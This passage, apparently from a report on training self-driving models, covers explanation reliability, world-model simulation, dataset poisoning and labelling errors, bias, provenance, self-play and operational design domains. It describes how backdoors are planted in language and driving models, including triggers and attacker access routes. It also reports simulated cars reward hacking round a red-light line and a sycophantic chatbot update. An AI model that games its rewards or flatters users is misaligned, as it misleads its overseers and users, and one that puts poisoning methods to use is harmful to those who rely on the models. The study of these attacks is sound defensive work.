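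The experiment with DriveWAM's text comes closer to measuring what a language model adds. Compared with fixed text, new text for each step reduced the error by 17% with 4,000 clips, 1% with 20,000 and 10% with 100,000. But Qwen3-VL also receives the route command, and the version with fixed text apparently does not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing, for example, that the car is about to turn left. A fairer comparison would give both versions the command.

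### When the explanation and the driving disagree

Language models sometimes hallucinate, fluently describing things that aren't there. techyes raised this risk in its report on EMMA and noted that chatbots such as Gemini can fail at reading clocks or counting objects. A driving model might similarly report a green arrow at a junction that has none, or two pedestrians where there are three.

Such errors are hard to spot because the model words wrong answers as confidently as right ones. One of Vanhoucke's slides shows a model answering a question about a parking sign with "Yes, you can park for up to 1 hour starting at 4pm," and a wrong answer would have looked the same. A conventional detector can also report an object that isn't there, but it usually attaches a position and a confidence score, which other software can compare with the lidar data.

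Whether a model acts on its own explanation is a separate question. It might correctly describe an officer waving cars through a red light and still output a path that keeps the car behind the stop line. It might also output the right path with a false reason, and the problem would go unnoticed until the path and the reason no longer matched.

In the architecture that Waymo presented at a conference on machine learning systems, the vision-language model produces the rationales and the world decoder produces the driving actions. The decoder uses numerical summaries from the vision-language model, so the explanation and the action have a common source. But the decoder doesn't use the written explanation as an instruction, so an engineer who reads "slowing for a cyclist" in the log after a crash can't assume the car slowed for that reason.

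DriveWAM feeds the text into the network that generates the video and the path, so the text can influence the driving. The lower average error suggests that it does, but doesn't show that the path follows the text in any given scene. The comparison with Alpamayo has the same limitation, because it scores only the path, not the reasoning.

A more direct test would be to replace "yield to the van" with "proceed" and leave the images unchanged. If the path stays the same, the explanation doesn't affect how the car drives, and a safety reviewer learns little from reading it. If the car pulls out, one false sentence could cause a crash. Ideally, the model would use the text to make choices that the images leave open, such as which way to turn, and ignore any text that the images contradict. To check this, developers need to test the model with deliberately wrong text as well as measure its accuracy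 with good text.

### Waymo's world model

Developers can also use web video to build driving simulators. Waymo based its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as images. According to Waymo, most simulation models for self-driving cars are trained only on their developers' road data, so they are limited to what those fleets have encountered.

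Engineers can control the simulation by specifying the car's actions, changing the road layout and other road users' behaviour, or describing the scene in words. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model can also replay a recorded event with the car making a different decision. For example, if the car yielded during a left turn, an engineer could simulate whether it could safely have gone first.

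Waymo says that methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A generative model can fill in parts of the scene that the cameras never recorded, such as anything hidden behind an oncoming van, but those parts are invented.

Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam and phone videos into simulations, with examples from Norway and Death Valley. It claims these have "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because they start from real footage. That is fair for what the camera captured, but a single dashcam doesn't record distances or the view to the sides, information that SelfD's developers also lacked. Waymo's model therefore has to generate plausible lidar data and any missing views.

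The elephant is a more extreme case. Genie may well have been trained on videos of elephants, but probably not on lidar recordings of them, so the elephant's lidar image is extrapolated from Waymo's recordings of other objects. How the elephant moves depends on which videos people chose to upload. Waymo's example is a "friendly elephant", and a car that practises only with friendly elephants may learn to leave too little room around them.

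Waymo presents the model mainly as a way to prepare for rare events and to set a more rigorous safety benchmark. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the driving system will also train on the generated edge cases. Unrealistic scenes may make test scores misleading, and if the system trains on them, they can change how the car drives. Waymo's announcement contains many demonstrations but no measurements of either effect.

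### Rare events and unchecked material

The argument for web pretraining is strongest for events that a fleet can't reasonably collect. Even after nearly 200 million driverless miles, Waymo still wanted to simulate situations that its cars had never observed. For example, a model that has processed thousands of pictures of lions needs far less driving data to recognise one on the road, and perhaps none. SelfD's results at night are modest evidence for this kind of transfer, since the only night scenes in its training came from YouTube.

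Critics can still object to the internet as a source of training data. People film what is striking, so the web contains many crashes and few uneventful junctions, and a model trained on it may misjudge how often things happen. Captions are often wrong, or describe what mattered to the photographer and leave out details that matter for driving, such as a child at the kerb. Nobody has checked whether most of this material is suitable for teaching driving, and the largest collections are too big for people to check.

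How serious this is depends on what the developer takes from the web. One person working 40 hours a week could watch all 1,700 hours of OpenDV in about ten months, and LFG's teacher models don't use the titles or comments. The general training data behind Gemini or Genie is far too large to check this way, so developers can only test the finished model. A false description also does less harm in a system like Waymo's, where the language model gives hints but does not steer, than in one where the text directly determines the path.

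The published benchmarks contain hardly any of the events that the disagreement is about, so they can't settle it. A developer could train two models on identical road data, one with web pretraining and one without, and test both on staged scenes with objects that the road data never included. The test would have to count both missed hazards and false detections, because a model that recognises every real hazard but also brakes for nonexistent ones on a motorway may cause more crashes than it prevents.

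## Experiments on hostile, mistaken and unrepresentative training data

A developer who trains a driving model on a large web dataset relies on data from strangers that nobody has fully checked. A few of these people may have planted harmful data, and many more will have made mistakes. The dataset may also leave out places and people that the car will encounter. Road data have the same kinds of gaps and mistakes, and attackers can sometimes tamper with them too.

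### Two hundred and fifty documents

Much of the research on data poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to plant one. If that were true, large models would be harder to poison, because even a tiny percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

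Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

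The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to attack. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In those experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

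The main experiment tested whether a trigger made a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and much simpler than a harmful driving decision. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic cautions that the main experiment's findings may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

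Anthropic also considers getting any document into the training data a much bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. But attackers can get text into web data in many ways. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a commonly used training dataset. That is more than 1,000 times the share needed to attack the largest model in the experiment.

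### Altered data in driving models

Driving models can have backdoors too. *BadDreamer* (2026) considers a developer who fine-tunes a world model on driving videos after an attacker has altered a small fraction of them. When the trigger is present, the world model predicts a clear road where there is a hazard, so the planner does not avoid it. Checking the recorded driving actions would not expose the attack, because it leaves them unchanged. Testing the model only on normal scenes would not expose it either, because the attack is designed not to show there.

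In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the trigger made a model give needlessly long answers, which would delay a car that waits for them. In one test, the attack worked 2.87% of the time with 5% of the data altered and 70.92% of the time with 20% altered. If the dataset stayed the same size, the higher percentage also meant more altered examples, so the test can't show which of the two made the attack work more often. The result therefore may not contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the percentage hardly mattered.

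For a large fleet, it matters whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of clips. In a training set of a million ten-second clips, like Tesla's in 2021, poisoning 20% would take 200,000 clips, or over 550 hours of driving. If a fixed number such as 250 were enough, the attacker would need only about 42 minutes of driving. Souly and colleagues' result for text gives no reason to assume that the same number applies to video.

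Researchers have also poisoned lane detectors, the networks that find lane markings in camera images. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents the first such attack with a physical trigger and reports tests on datasets and vehicles. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes a test on a small robot that drove through an indoor laboratory at 1 km/h. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded in 57% of 100 photographs taken on four closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%.

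Misreading one camera image may have little effect on a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car that processes 20 images a second travels only 70 centimetres between images, and its steering can't change much in that time. An error that persists for several seconds is far more dangerous. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which many successful attacks on a model did not make the vehicle fail, largely because the attacks ignored physical limits such as steering rates. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues began their search with 9,748 papers and ended with 21 that they considered highly relevant to failures of the whole vehicle.

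The weakness extends beyond cameras and lanes. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports that models trained by plain imitation are highly vulnerable to altered demonstrations, even when the labels remain correct. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, studied poisoning in three-dimensional point clouds, the kind of data that lidar records. Earlier studies, mostly of ordinary images, had suggested that adding synthetic examples to a dataset could counteract poisoning, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features. Lazrag and colleagues found that the poison carried over into the synthetic examples and disturbed the classifiers trained on them. They used generic object shapes instead of scans of real roads, and assumed that an attacker could alter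 up to 40% of the training data. Their result is a good reason not to rely on synthetic data to clean a poisoned dataset, but it doesn't measure the danger to a car.

### Who can add data

The attacker in these experiments already has access to the training data. How hard that access is to get depends on the collection:

| Collection | Who can add material | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
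| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish or edit a page, or buy an expired domain from the list | Automatic filters, and the chance that the crawler misses the page |
| Crowdsourced dashcam videos | Anyone who can upload a driving video | The developer's choice of videos and checks on them |
| A company's fleet log | People who drive or tamper with its cars, its staff, and its labelling contractors | Access controls, and the rules that decide which clips to keep |

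In *GHOST*, Frelek, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 30 hours of YouTube driving video, taken from recordings of 20 minutes to three hours. A three-hour video could make up a tenth of a collection that size, but less than 0.2% of OpenDV, a dashcam collection of 1,700 hours. The smaller collection is far easier to check, though, because one person can watch 30 hours of video in a week.

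Outsiders can affect a fleet log without breaking into anything, by staging a strange scene in front of a passing car's cameras. But they have to turn up in person for every attempt, and they can't easily tell whether the company will save the clip or train on it. Contractors have more direct access to the data. Souly and colleagues note that language model developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages. A driving company that pays an outside firm to label its clips is similarly exposed.

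### Separating helpful users from trolls

A system that learns from live users, as Microsoft intended Tay to do, needs a way to determine which of them to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to do this at Meta AI in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to distinguish safe chat messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. When all the users were helpful, the classifier misclassified 4% of test messages. When half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it misclassified 31%.

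To filter out the trolls, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the users' labels on the rest. Removing every message where the prediction and the label disagreed lowered the error to 19%. Also removing all messages from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often lowered it to 12%. Removing exactly the mislabelled messages, which is possible only when the experimenter knows who the trolls are, would have lowered it to 8%.

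The filter failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. Filtering raised the error from 21% to 28%. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the models had little basis for identifying the trolls' labels as wrong. A filter that learns what is normal from the data it is checking will have this problem whenever an attacker supplies all the examples of some rare case.

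Ju and colleagues also examined 527 messages from real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. The researchers did not study what happens when a model learns from its users over many rounds, where early mistakes could grow.

Users can also distort a model's training unintentionally. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot too flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this helped weaken the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Passengers' ratings could have a similar effect on a robotaxi if people rate hurried driving more highly.

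Ju and colleagues' results support keeping track of which driver produced each clip of road data. One instance of late braking may have been unavoidable, but thirty in a month from the same driver suggest that this driver is a poor example to learn from.

### Wrong labels

Most bad labels are accidental. In *A popular self-driving car dataset is missing labels for hundreds of pedestrians* (2020), the software company Roboflow reported checking a dataset that Udacity, an online education company, had published for its students. Roboflow found errors or omissions in about a third of the 15,000 images, including unlabelled pedestrians and cyclists. The dataset was meant for teaching, so this error rate is weak evidence about the data companies use in their cars.

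If the network detects an unlabelled pedestrian during training, the training procedure counts the detection as an error and adjusts the network to avoid repeating it. A few random omissions among thousands of correct labels have a limited effect. But if labellers consistently overlook people half hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to overlook them too, and the same omission in the test data will hide the fault.

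Published datasets often give too little information for a user to estimate how many labels are wrong. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm reviewed the documentation of three widely used datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). All three document their sensor calibration and evaluation methods well, but they provide only partial evidence of accurate labels because their publications don't report the results of label audits. The labels may still be good, but a developer who needs an error rate has to measure it.

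### Places and people missing from the data

A test set can also hide gaps in coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of map-making networks by Lilja and colleagues, who found that the training and test data in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often include the same places. A network can then do well partly by memorizing the streets. When the researchers separated the data so that no place appeared in both sets, performance dropped significantly.

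Accuracy can drop even more between countries. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested networks that detect cars in three dimensions. Accuracy fell drastically when a detector trained on one country's data was tested on another's, mainly because American cars are larger than German ones. Correcting for the average size of local cars recovered much of the loss. Few regional differences will be as easy to fix as car size, which a developer can look up. For example, a developer has to observe how drivers in a new city behave when someone is waiting to turn left.

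*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided the pedestrians in a large driving dataset into two groups by skin tone and found that the detectors it tested performed worse on the group with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found the clearest gap in age, as the detectors missed children considerably more often than adults. It also found differences between men and women at night.

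More pictures of children would help, but part of the difficulty is that children are smaller. By the camera formula used earlier for the van, with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels tall at 30 metres, while a child of 1.1 metres appears only 55 pixels tall. Both studies tested research detectors on camera images. Lidar gives a car a second way to detect people, which doesn't depend on street lighting, so these gaps may be much smaller in some finished cars.

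An average accuracy can almost entirely hide a gap in detection between adults and children. Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children, and one pedestrian in twenty is a child. It then misses 11% of all pedestrians, only one percentage point more than if it missed children at the same rate as adults. A developer has to label the pedestrians' ages in the test data to notice the problem.

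### Bad driving in accurate recordings

A recording can be genuine and correctly labelled and still show someone driving badly. Ordinary drivers speed, roll through stop signs, follow too closely and cut corners. Imitation learning treats all of this as correct driving.

Whether a model picks up these habits from web video depends on the method. SelfD trained its model on the model's own guesses rather than on what the YouTube drivers did. Frelek and colleagues' network learns from the drivers' real behaviour. Software reconstructs each car's path over the next five seconds and draws it on the image, and the network learns to mark the same area of road. If a driver cuts a corner, the marked area includes part of the oncoming lane.

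The researchers kept about 650,000 frames and automatically discarded about 100,000 in which the reconstruction had evidently failed, for example because the car was moving but the software found no path. This check removes faulty geometry, but it would not remove an accurate reconstruction of a car running a red light. Their training also penalises the network less for marking too much road than for missing part of the driver's path, because they want it to suggest several possible routes. It could therefore suggest even a manoeuvre that only a minority of drivers make.

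Companies with their own fleets have more information about how each car was driven. They can compare a car's recorded speed with the limit on a map, or check whether it stopped completely at a stop line. People can also grade the driving. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes Tesla labellers choosing clips that showed what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Waymo's Critic automatically flags poor driving in the logs.

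Strict filters can discard useful data. A driver who crosses the centre line to leave room for a cyclist breaks a simple rule but may be driving well, and a filter that rejects all hard braking would throw out emergencies. Strict filters can also reject recoveries from mistakes, which are very important for imitation learning, because these clips include the mistake itself. A developer can keep such a clip but train only on the part after the error, provided someone has marked where the error ends.

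### Following one mislabelled clip

A provenance record lets a developer trace a fault in a model back to its data, and from there to other data with the same fault. For a driving clip, a useful record includes:

- the car, driver or website it came from, and the time and place of recording;
- the type of camera or lidar, its calibration and its software version;
- the consent or licence that allows the developer to use the clip;
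- every label it has had, who or what produced each one, and when;
- every model that has trained on it, and every test that has used it.

Suppose a test car is turning left when a person on an electric scooter comes out from behind the waiting van. The car starts to pull out, and the safety driver brakes. The logs show that the network detected the rider but predicted walking speed. At 20 km/h, the rider would cover the remaining 10 metres in under two seconds, whereas someone walking would need about seven. The following investigation is invented, but it shows how the developer could use each part of the record:

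1. An engineer searches the training data for similar scenes and finds a clip in which a scooter rider has the label "pedestrian". According to the record, version 12 of the automatic labelling software produced the label, and no person checked it.
2. The engineer looks up what else version 12 labelled, and finds 40,000 clips with pedestrians. Labellers check 400 of them at random and find the same error in 12. That is 3%, which suggests about 1,200 bad clips in total.
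3. Labellers search all 40,000 clips for scooter riders and correct them, keeping the old labels in the record.
4. The engineer checks the test data. Version 12 labelled some of that too, so the tests had been marking the network's mistake as correct.
5. The record lists two models that trained on the bad clips, one of them already in customers' cars. The developer retrains both with the corrected labels.
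6. The developer tests the new models on scooter scenes kept out of training, and repeats all the older tests, because retraining can disturb behaviour that was fine before.

Without the record, the engineer could have corrected only the first clip and left about 1,200 others unchanged. The record also helps when a car owner withdraws consent or a developer learns that a contractor tampered with labels.

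Records can also prevent some attacks. A developer who stores a digital fingerprint of each file on a list of web addresses will notice if someone later buys an expired domain and replaces the file. But this check won't catch a file that was malicious from the start, because its fingerprint will still match. An accurate record of who uploaded a video also doesn't make the video trustworthy if the uploader is unknown.

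### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties that developers should consider under it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Some of these correspond to the problems above. A dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Training and test data from the same streets lack independence. Traceability requires a record like the scooter clip's, and temporality means accounting for how data age as roads and traffic change.

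The specification treats a dataset much like a safety-critical part. The developer derives requirements from the conditions in which the car will drive, designs and builds the dataset, and then checks whether it meets its written requirements (verification) and suits its purpose (validation). The developer continues to maintain the dataset after release. At each of the first three stages, the developer also analyses what could go wrong, such as what would happen if the dataset lacked pedestrians at night.

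Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of requirements that software can check. One is that a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled would fail. This check would detect a batch that never reached the labellers, but not wrong labels or 10,000 nearly identical images of an empty motorway. Another requirement is that pedestrians in the dataset be at most 70% hidden. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes a child whose head is all that shows above a parked car's bonnet. A dataset's safety therefore depends on who writes the requirements, and a dataset that meets them exactly may still be unsafe.

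The framework also covers hostile data in less depth than mistakes. Abbaspour and colleagues leave protection against attacks and unauthorised changes largely to future research. A backdoor like the one in *BadDreamer* could pass their example checks, because the altered videos would count towards the total and their labels would be intact.

The evidence for the framework is a worked example and a review of existing datasets, not crash figures. Such checks plausibly prevent crashes, because missing night scenes and wrong labels have been shown to make models worse. Measuring the effect on the road would be difficult even for a company with complete records, because developers usually change their networks, sensors and service area in the same period as they improve their datasets, and any of these could account for a change in the crash rate.

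## Simulated training and limits on where the car may drive

Dataset checks cover data that has already been recorded. In a simulator or another buffered environment, a system can gain new experience without hurting anybody. Developers also restrict where the finished car may drive, for example to one city in good weather. Both approaches make the problem smaller, but developers can control every event in a simulator, while on a real drive they can control only the place, time and speed.

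### Practising against copies of itself

In self-play, copies of one policy drive among each other and learn from rewards. This doesn't require recorded human driving or hand-written scenarios. In the left-turn example, the same network controls both the turning car and the oncoming van. At first both drive badly and often collide. As the turning car gets better at choosing gaps, the van gets better at reacting, so the traffic improves as fast as the learner does. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a simulator for self-play, calls this an automatic curriculum and notes that the same principle led to breakthroughs in Go and the video game Dota.

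In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, to apply self-play to driving on a far larger scale than earlier work. They placed up to 150 road users at random on artificial maps and gave each a destination. The eight maps had 136 km of lanes in total. One network with six million parameters controlled every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The simulator gave the network the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights, rather than camera images.

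The reward favoured reaching the destination and keeping to the lane, and penalised collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. The researchers randomised the weights of these terms for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the weights of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to learn to drive among road users with unknown habits.

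A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. In one diagnostic test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights. Early in training, the cars managed only the right turn. They learned unprotected left turns and U-turns later, and all the cars got through reliably only after the full run. The training used no recorded human driving, although the designers used their knowledge of lanes, lights and comfort to define the reward.

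The researchers then tested the network on three benchmarks without any further training. CARLA uses artificial towns, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded drives. On each, the network beat the best systems built for that benchmark. On Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the network's fault. In the rest, the scene began with a collision already under way, or a simulated car did something such as swerve into the network's car.

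The tests in nuPlan and Waymax used recorded drives, but versions of a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. These cars followed lane centres or recorded paths and adjusted their speed. Unlike some human drivers, they didn't wave others through or speed up out of spite to close a gap.

In a separate long-distance test, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. The comparison is weak because the researchers reduced the random disturbances for this test and had each car share the road only with copies of itself, all set to put safety first. The researchers say that they largely left out perception and that nobody can make claims about the physical world until the policy has been transferred there.

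### What went wrong in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system that they could eventually use in their own city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), they trained two networks on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. The networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less practice, 630 simulated years for one and 57 for the other. They scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Scale probably explains part of the gap, but the researchers also found more specific causes by watching recordings of the failures.

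Their simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, driven round the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. This is called reward hacking: the system collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted. The cars that drove off empty were a thought experiment, but this happened, if only in simulation. (Most of the other violations came from a difference in rules. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.)

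Priority rules didn't emerge either. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction on a collision course, one of them on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the network changed what happened in only one scene. Two copies of the same network can presumably settle who goes first without the line, because each reacts in a way that suits the other. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

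*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for driving like a human, derived from a large traffic model. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both methods rely on some human data, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

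At pedestrian crossings, the Tartu car stopped for 39% of the people waiting at the kerb. When someone was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases and passed behind them in 71%. Pedestrians in the simulator followed fixed paths, so they never hesitated, dropped anything or jumped back. Driving close behind a pedestrian was therefore safer in training than it would be in Tartu.

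Simple physics also let early versions take sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. Their cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the training included random variation in how strongly a car responds to steering and acceleration. If a policy needs this much preparation to move from one simulator to another, success in a single simulator is poor evidence of how it will drive on a real road.

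### Giving the self-play driver cameras

A real car has camera images and lidar measurements where GIGAFLOW's network had exact positions. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, most of whom work at the simulation company Applied Intuition, found a way to carry a self-play policy over to camera input:

1. Train a "teacher" by self-play on exact positions, for over 2.4 billion km, and then freeze it.
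2. Take 1.83 million camera images from recorded drives, about 51 hours in total, each paired with a list of what was around the car.
3. Give the list to the teacher and the image to a "student", which has the teacher's planning layers but reads the scene with a vision network.
4. Adjust the layers that connect the vision network to the planner until the student chooses the same actions as the teacher.

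The training minimises

L = KL(π_T ‖ π_S) + 0.5 · L_struct

The KL term measures how far the student's action probabilities π_S are from the teacher's, π_T. If there are only two possible actions and the teacher gives braking a probability of 90%, the term is zero when the student also gives it 90% and about 1.76 when the student gives it 10%. L_struct penalises the student for treating two scenes as different when the teacher treats them as similar, or the reverse.

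Humans drove the cars that recorded the images, but the student never copies their paths. If the driver in a clip cuts a corner, the student still learns what the teacher would have done there. This avoids imitation learning's problem of copying human drivers' bad habits, though the student can still learn any bad habits the teacher has.

Xiong and colleagues tested the student on HUGSim, a closed-loop benchmark that renders realistic images from recorded scenes. A perfect score is 1.

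| System | Easy | Hard | Extreme | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, trained by imitation | 0.634 | 0.289 | 0.098 | 0.360 |
| ECO, best published rival | 0.764 | 0.405 | 0.255 | 0.452 |
| TerraTransfer student, with camera | 0.769 | 0.560 | 0.150 | 0.490 |
| TerraTransfer teacher, with exact positions | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.185 | 0.520 |

The student lost little of the teacher's ability, even though its training images came from a different dataset with different cameras. Its lead over ECO is less certain. The student outputs one immediate action instead of a planned path, so the researchers had to calculate two parts of its score, comfort and time to collision, differently. The score also fell from 0.461 to 0.445 when they raised the share of training images from 60% to 80%, so differences of a few hundredths may be partly noise. In the extreme scenes, where other cars may deliberately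 hit the self-driving car, the student drove so cautiously that it often didn't finish the route.

A more serious weakness of both teacher and student comes from the teacher's training data, which represented road users as boxes without brake lights or hand signals. A police officer waving left-turning cars through a red light would appear to the teacher only as a box standing in the road. The student's camera records the officer's arm, but the training rewards the student for matching a teacher that has no information about it. Xiong and colleagues hope to add such cues later by training on real-world data. Their simulator also gave the policy little practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and had incomplete support for traffic signals.

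All of this took place in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) claims that its self-play policies drive robustly from real-world observations after light adaptation of their perception, but its evidence comes from simulation and benchmarks.

### A learned simulator and a real car

comma.ai's policies did reach public roads. Their simulators were built from recordings, up to 400,000 one-minute clips for the world model, so this was not training without human data. Goff and colleagues describe several ways in which such simulators mislead a learner.

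Their simpler simulator takes a recorded image and shifts it to show what the camera would have captured from another position. The further the simulated car strays from the recorded path, the more distorted the image becomes. The policy learned to infer from the distortion what it should do next, which it could not do on the road because real camera images don't have this distortion. The researchers reduced the problem by adding noise to the vision network's output, which limited the output to about 700 bits of information per image.

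This simulator also can't show how a nearby driver would react if the car swerved. The learned world model can generate new events, but the researchers gave it the end of each recorded clip as a target. A simulated traffic light may therefore turn green because the real one turned green a few seconds later in the recording.

In the product, the policy controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise control with radar set the speed, and a human driver supervised. The trial with openpilot users therefore provides evidence about supervised steering, but it does not show whether a policy trained this way could judge a gap in front of a van.

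### Testing the dangerous moments

Simulators are useful for testing as well as training. Most miles are uneventful, so a test in ordinary simulated traffic needs an enormous number of them to produce a few crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed this by training the cars around the one being tested. These background cars mostly drive normally but learn when a sudden manoeuvre, such as cutting in, would reveal the most about the tested car. "Dense" refers to the training data, since the networks learn only from safety-critical moments, according to Michigan Engineering (2023), the engineering school where part of the team worked.

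A test full of aggressive drivers would make any car look dangerous, so the result needs a correction. The standard one, called importance sampling, is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ c_i · (p_i / q_i)

where n is the number of tests, c_i is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p_i is how likely the other cars' behaviour would be in ordinary traffic, and q_i is how likely it was in the test. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the background cars do so once in ten. Each crash that follows then counts as one thousandth of a crash. The team reported that its method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. It also tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

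The estimated crash rate depends on p, which comes from a model of how people normally drive. If that model makes dangerous cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be ten times too low. If it assigns zero probability to an event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, that event never appears in the test.

### How an operational design domain works

SAE J3016 is the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) covers limits on geography, weather and time of day, as well as requirements for the road and its traffic. A Level 4 system drives without human help inside its ODD. Level 5 would have no such limits. Putting an ODD into practice involves four tasks:

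1. **Specify the conditions.** A limit has to be measurable. "Light rain" is no use to a computer, but "up to 10 mm an hour" is. The area is usually a geofence, a boundary on a map that the car will not cross.
2. **Detect an exit.** The car compares its surroundings with the limits, using its sensors, its map, weather data and reports from the rest of the fleet.
3. **Hand over or stop.** At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition by itself, which usually means stopping somewhere safe.
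4. **Extend the limits after testing.** The developer collects data in the new conditions, retrains, and tests in simulation, on a track and with safety drivers. Limits can also shrink again, as they did for Waymo on freeways in 2026.

The written conditions in an ODD may not match the recordings a model learned from. A street parade on a dry Saturday morning can meet every condition in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data.

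### A downpour in the middle of a left turn

Suppose a robotaxi service covers part of a city. Its ODD allows roads with limits of up to 50 km/h and rain of up to 10 mm an hour. The forecast is for showers, and the service is running normally when a storm brings 30 mm an hour. (The service and its figures are invented.)

A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

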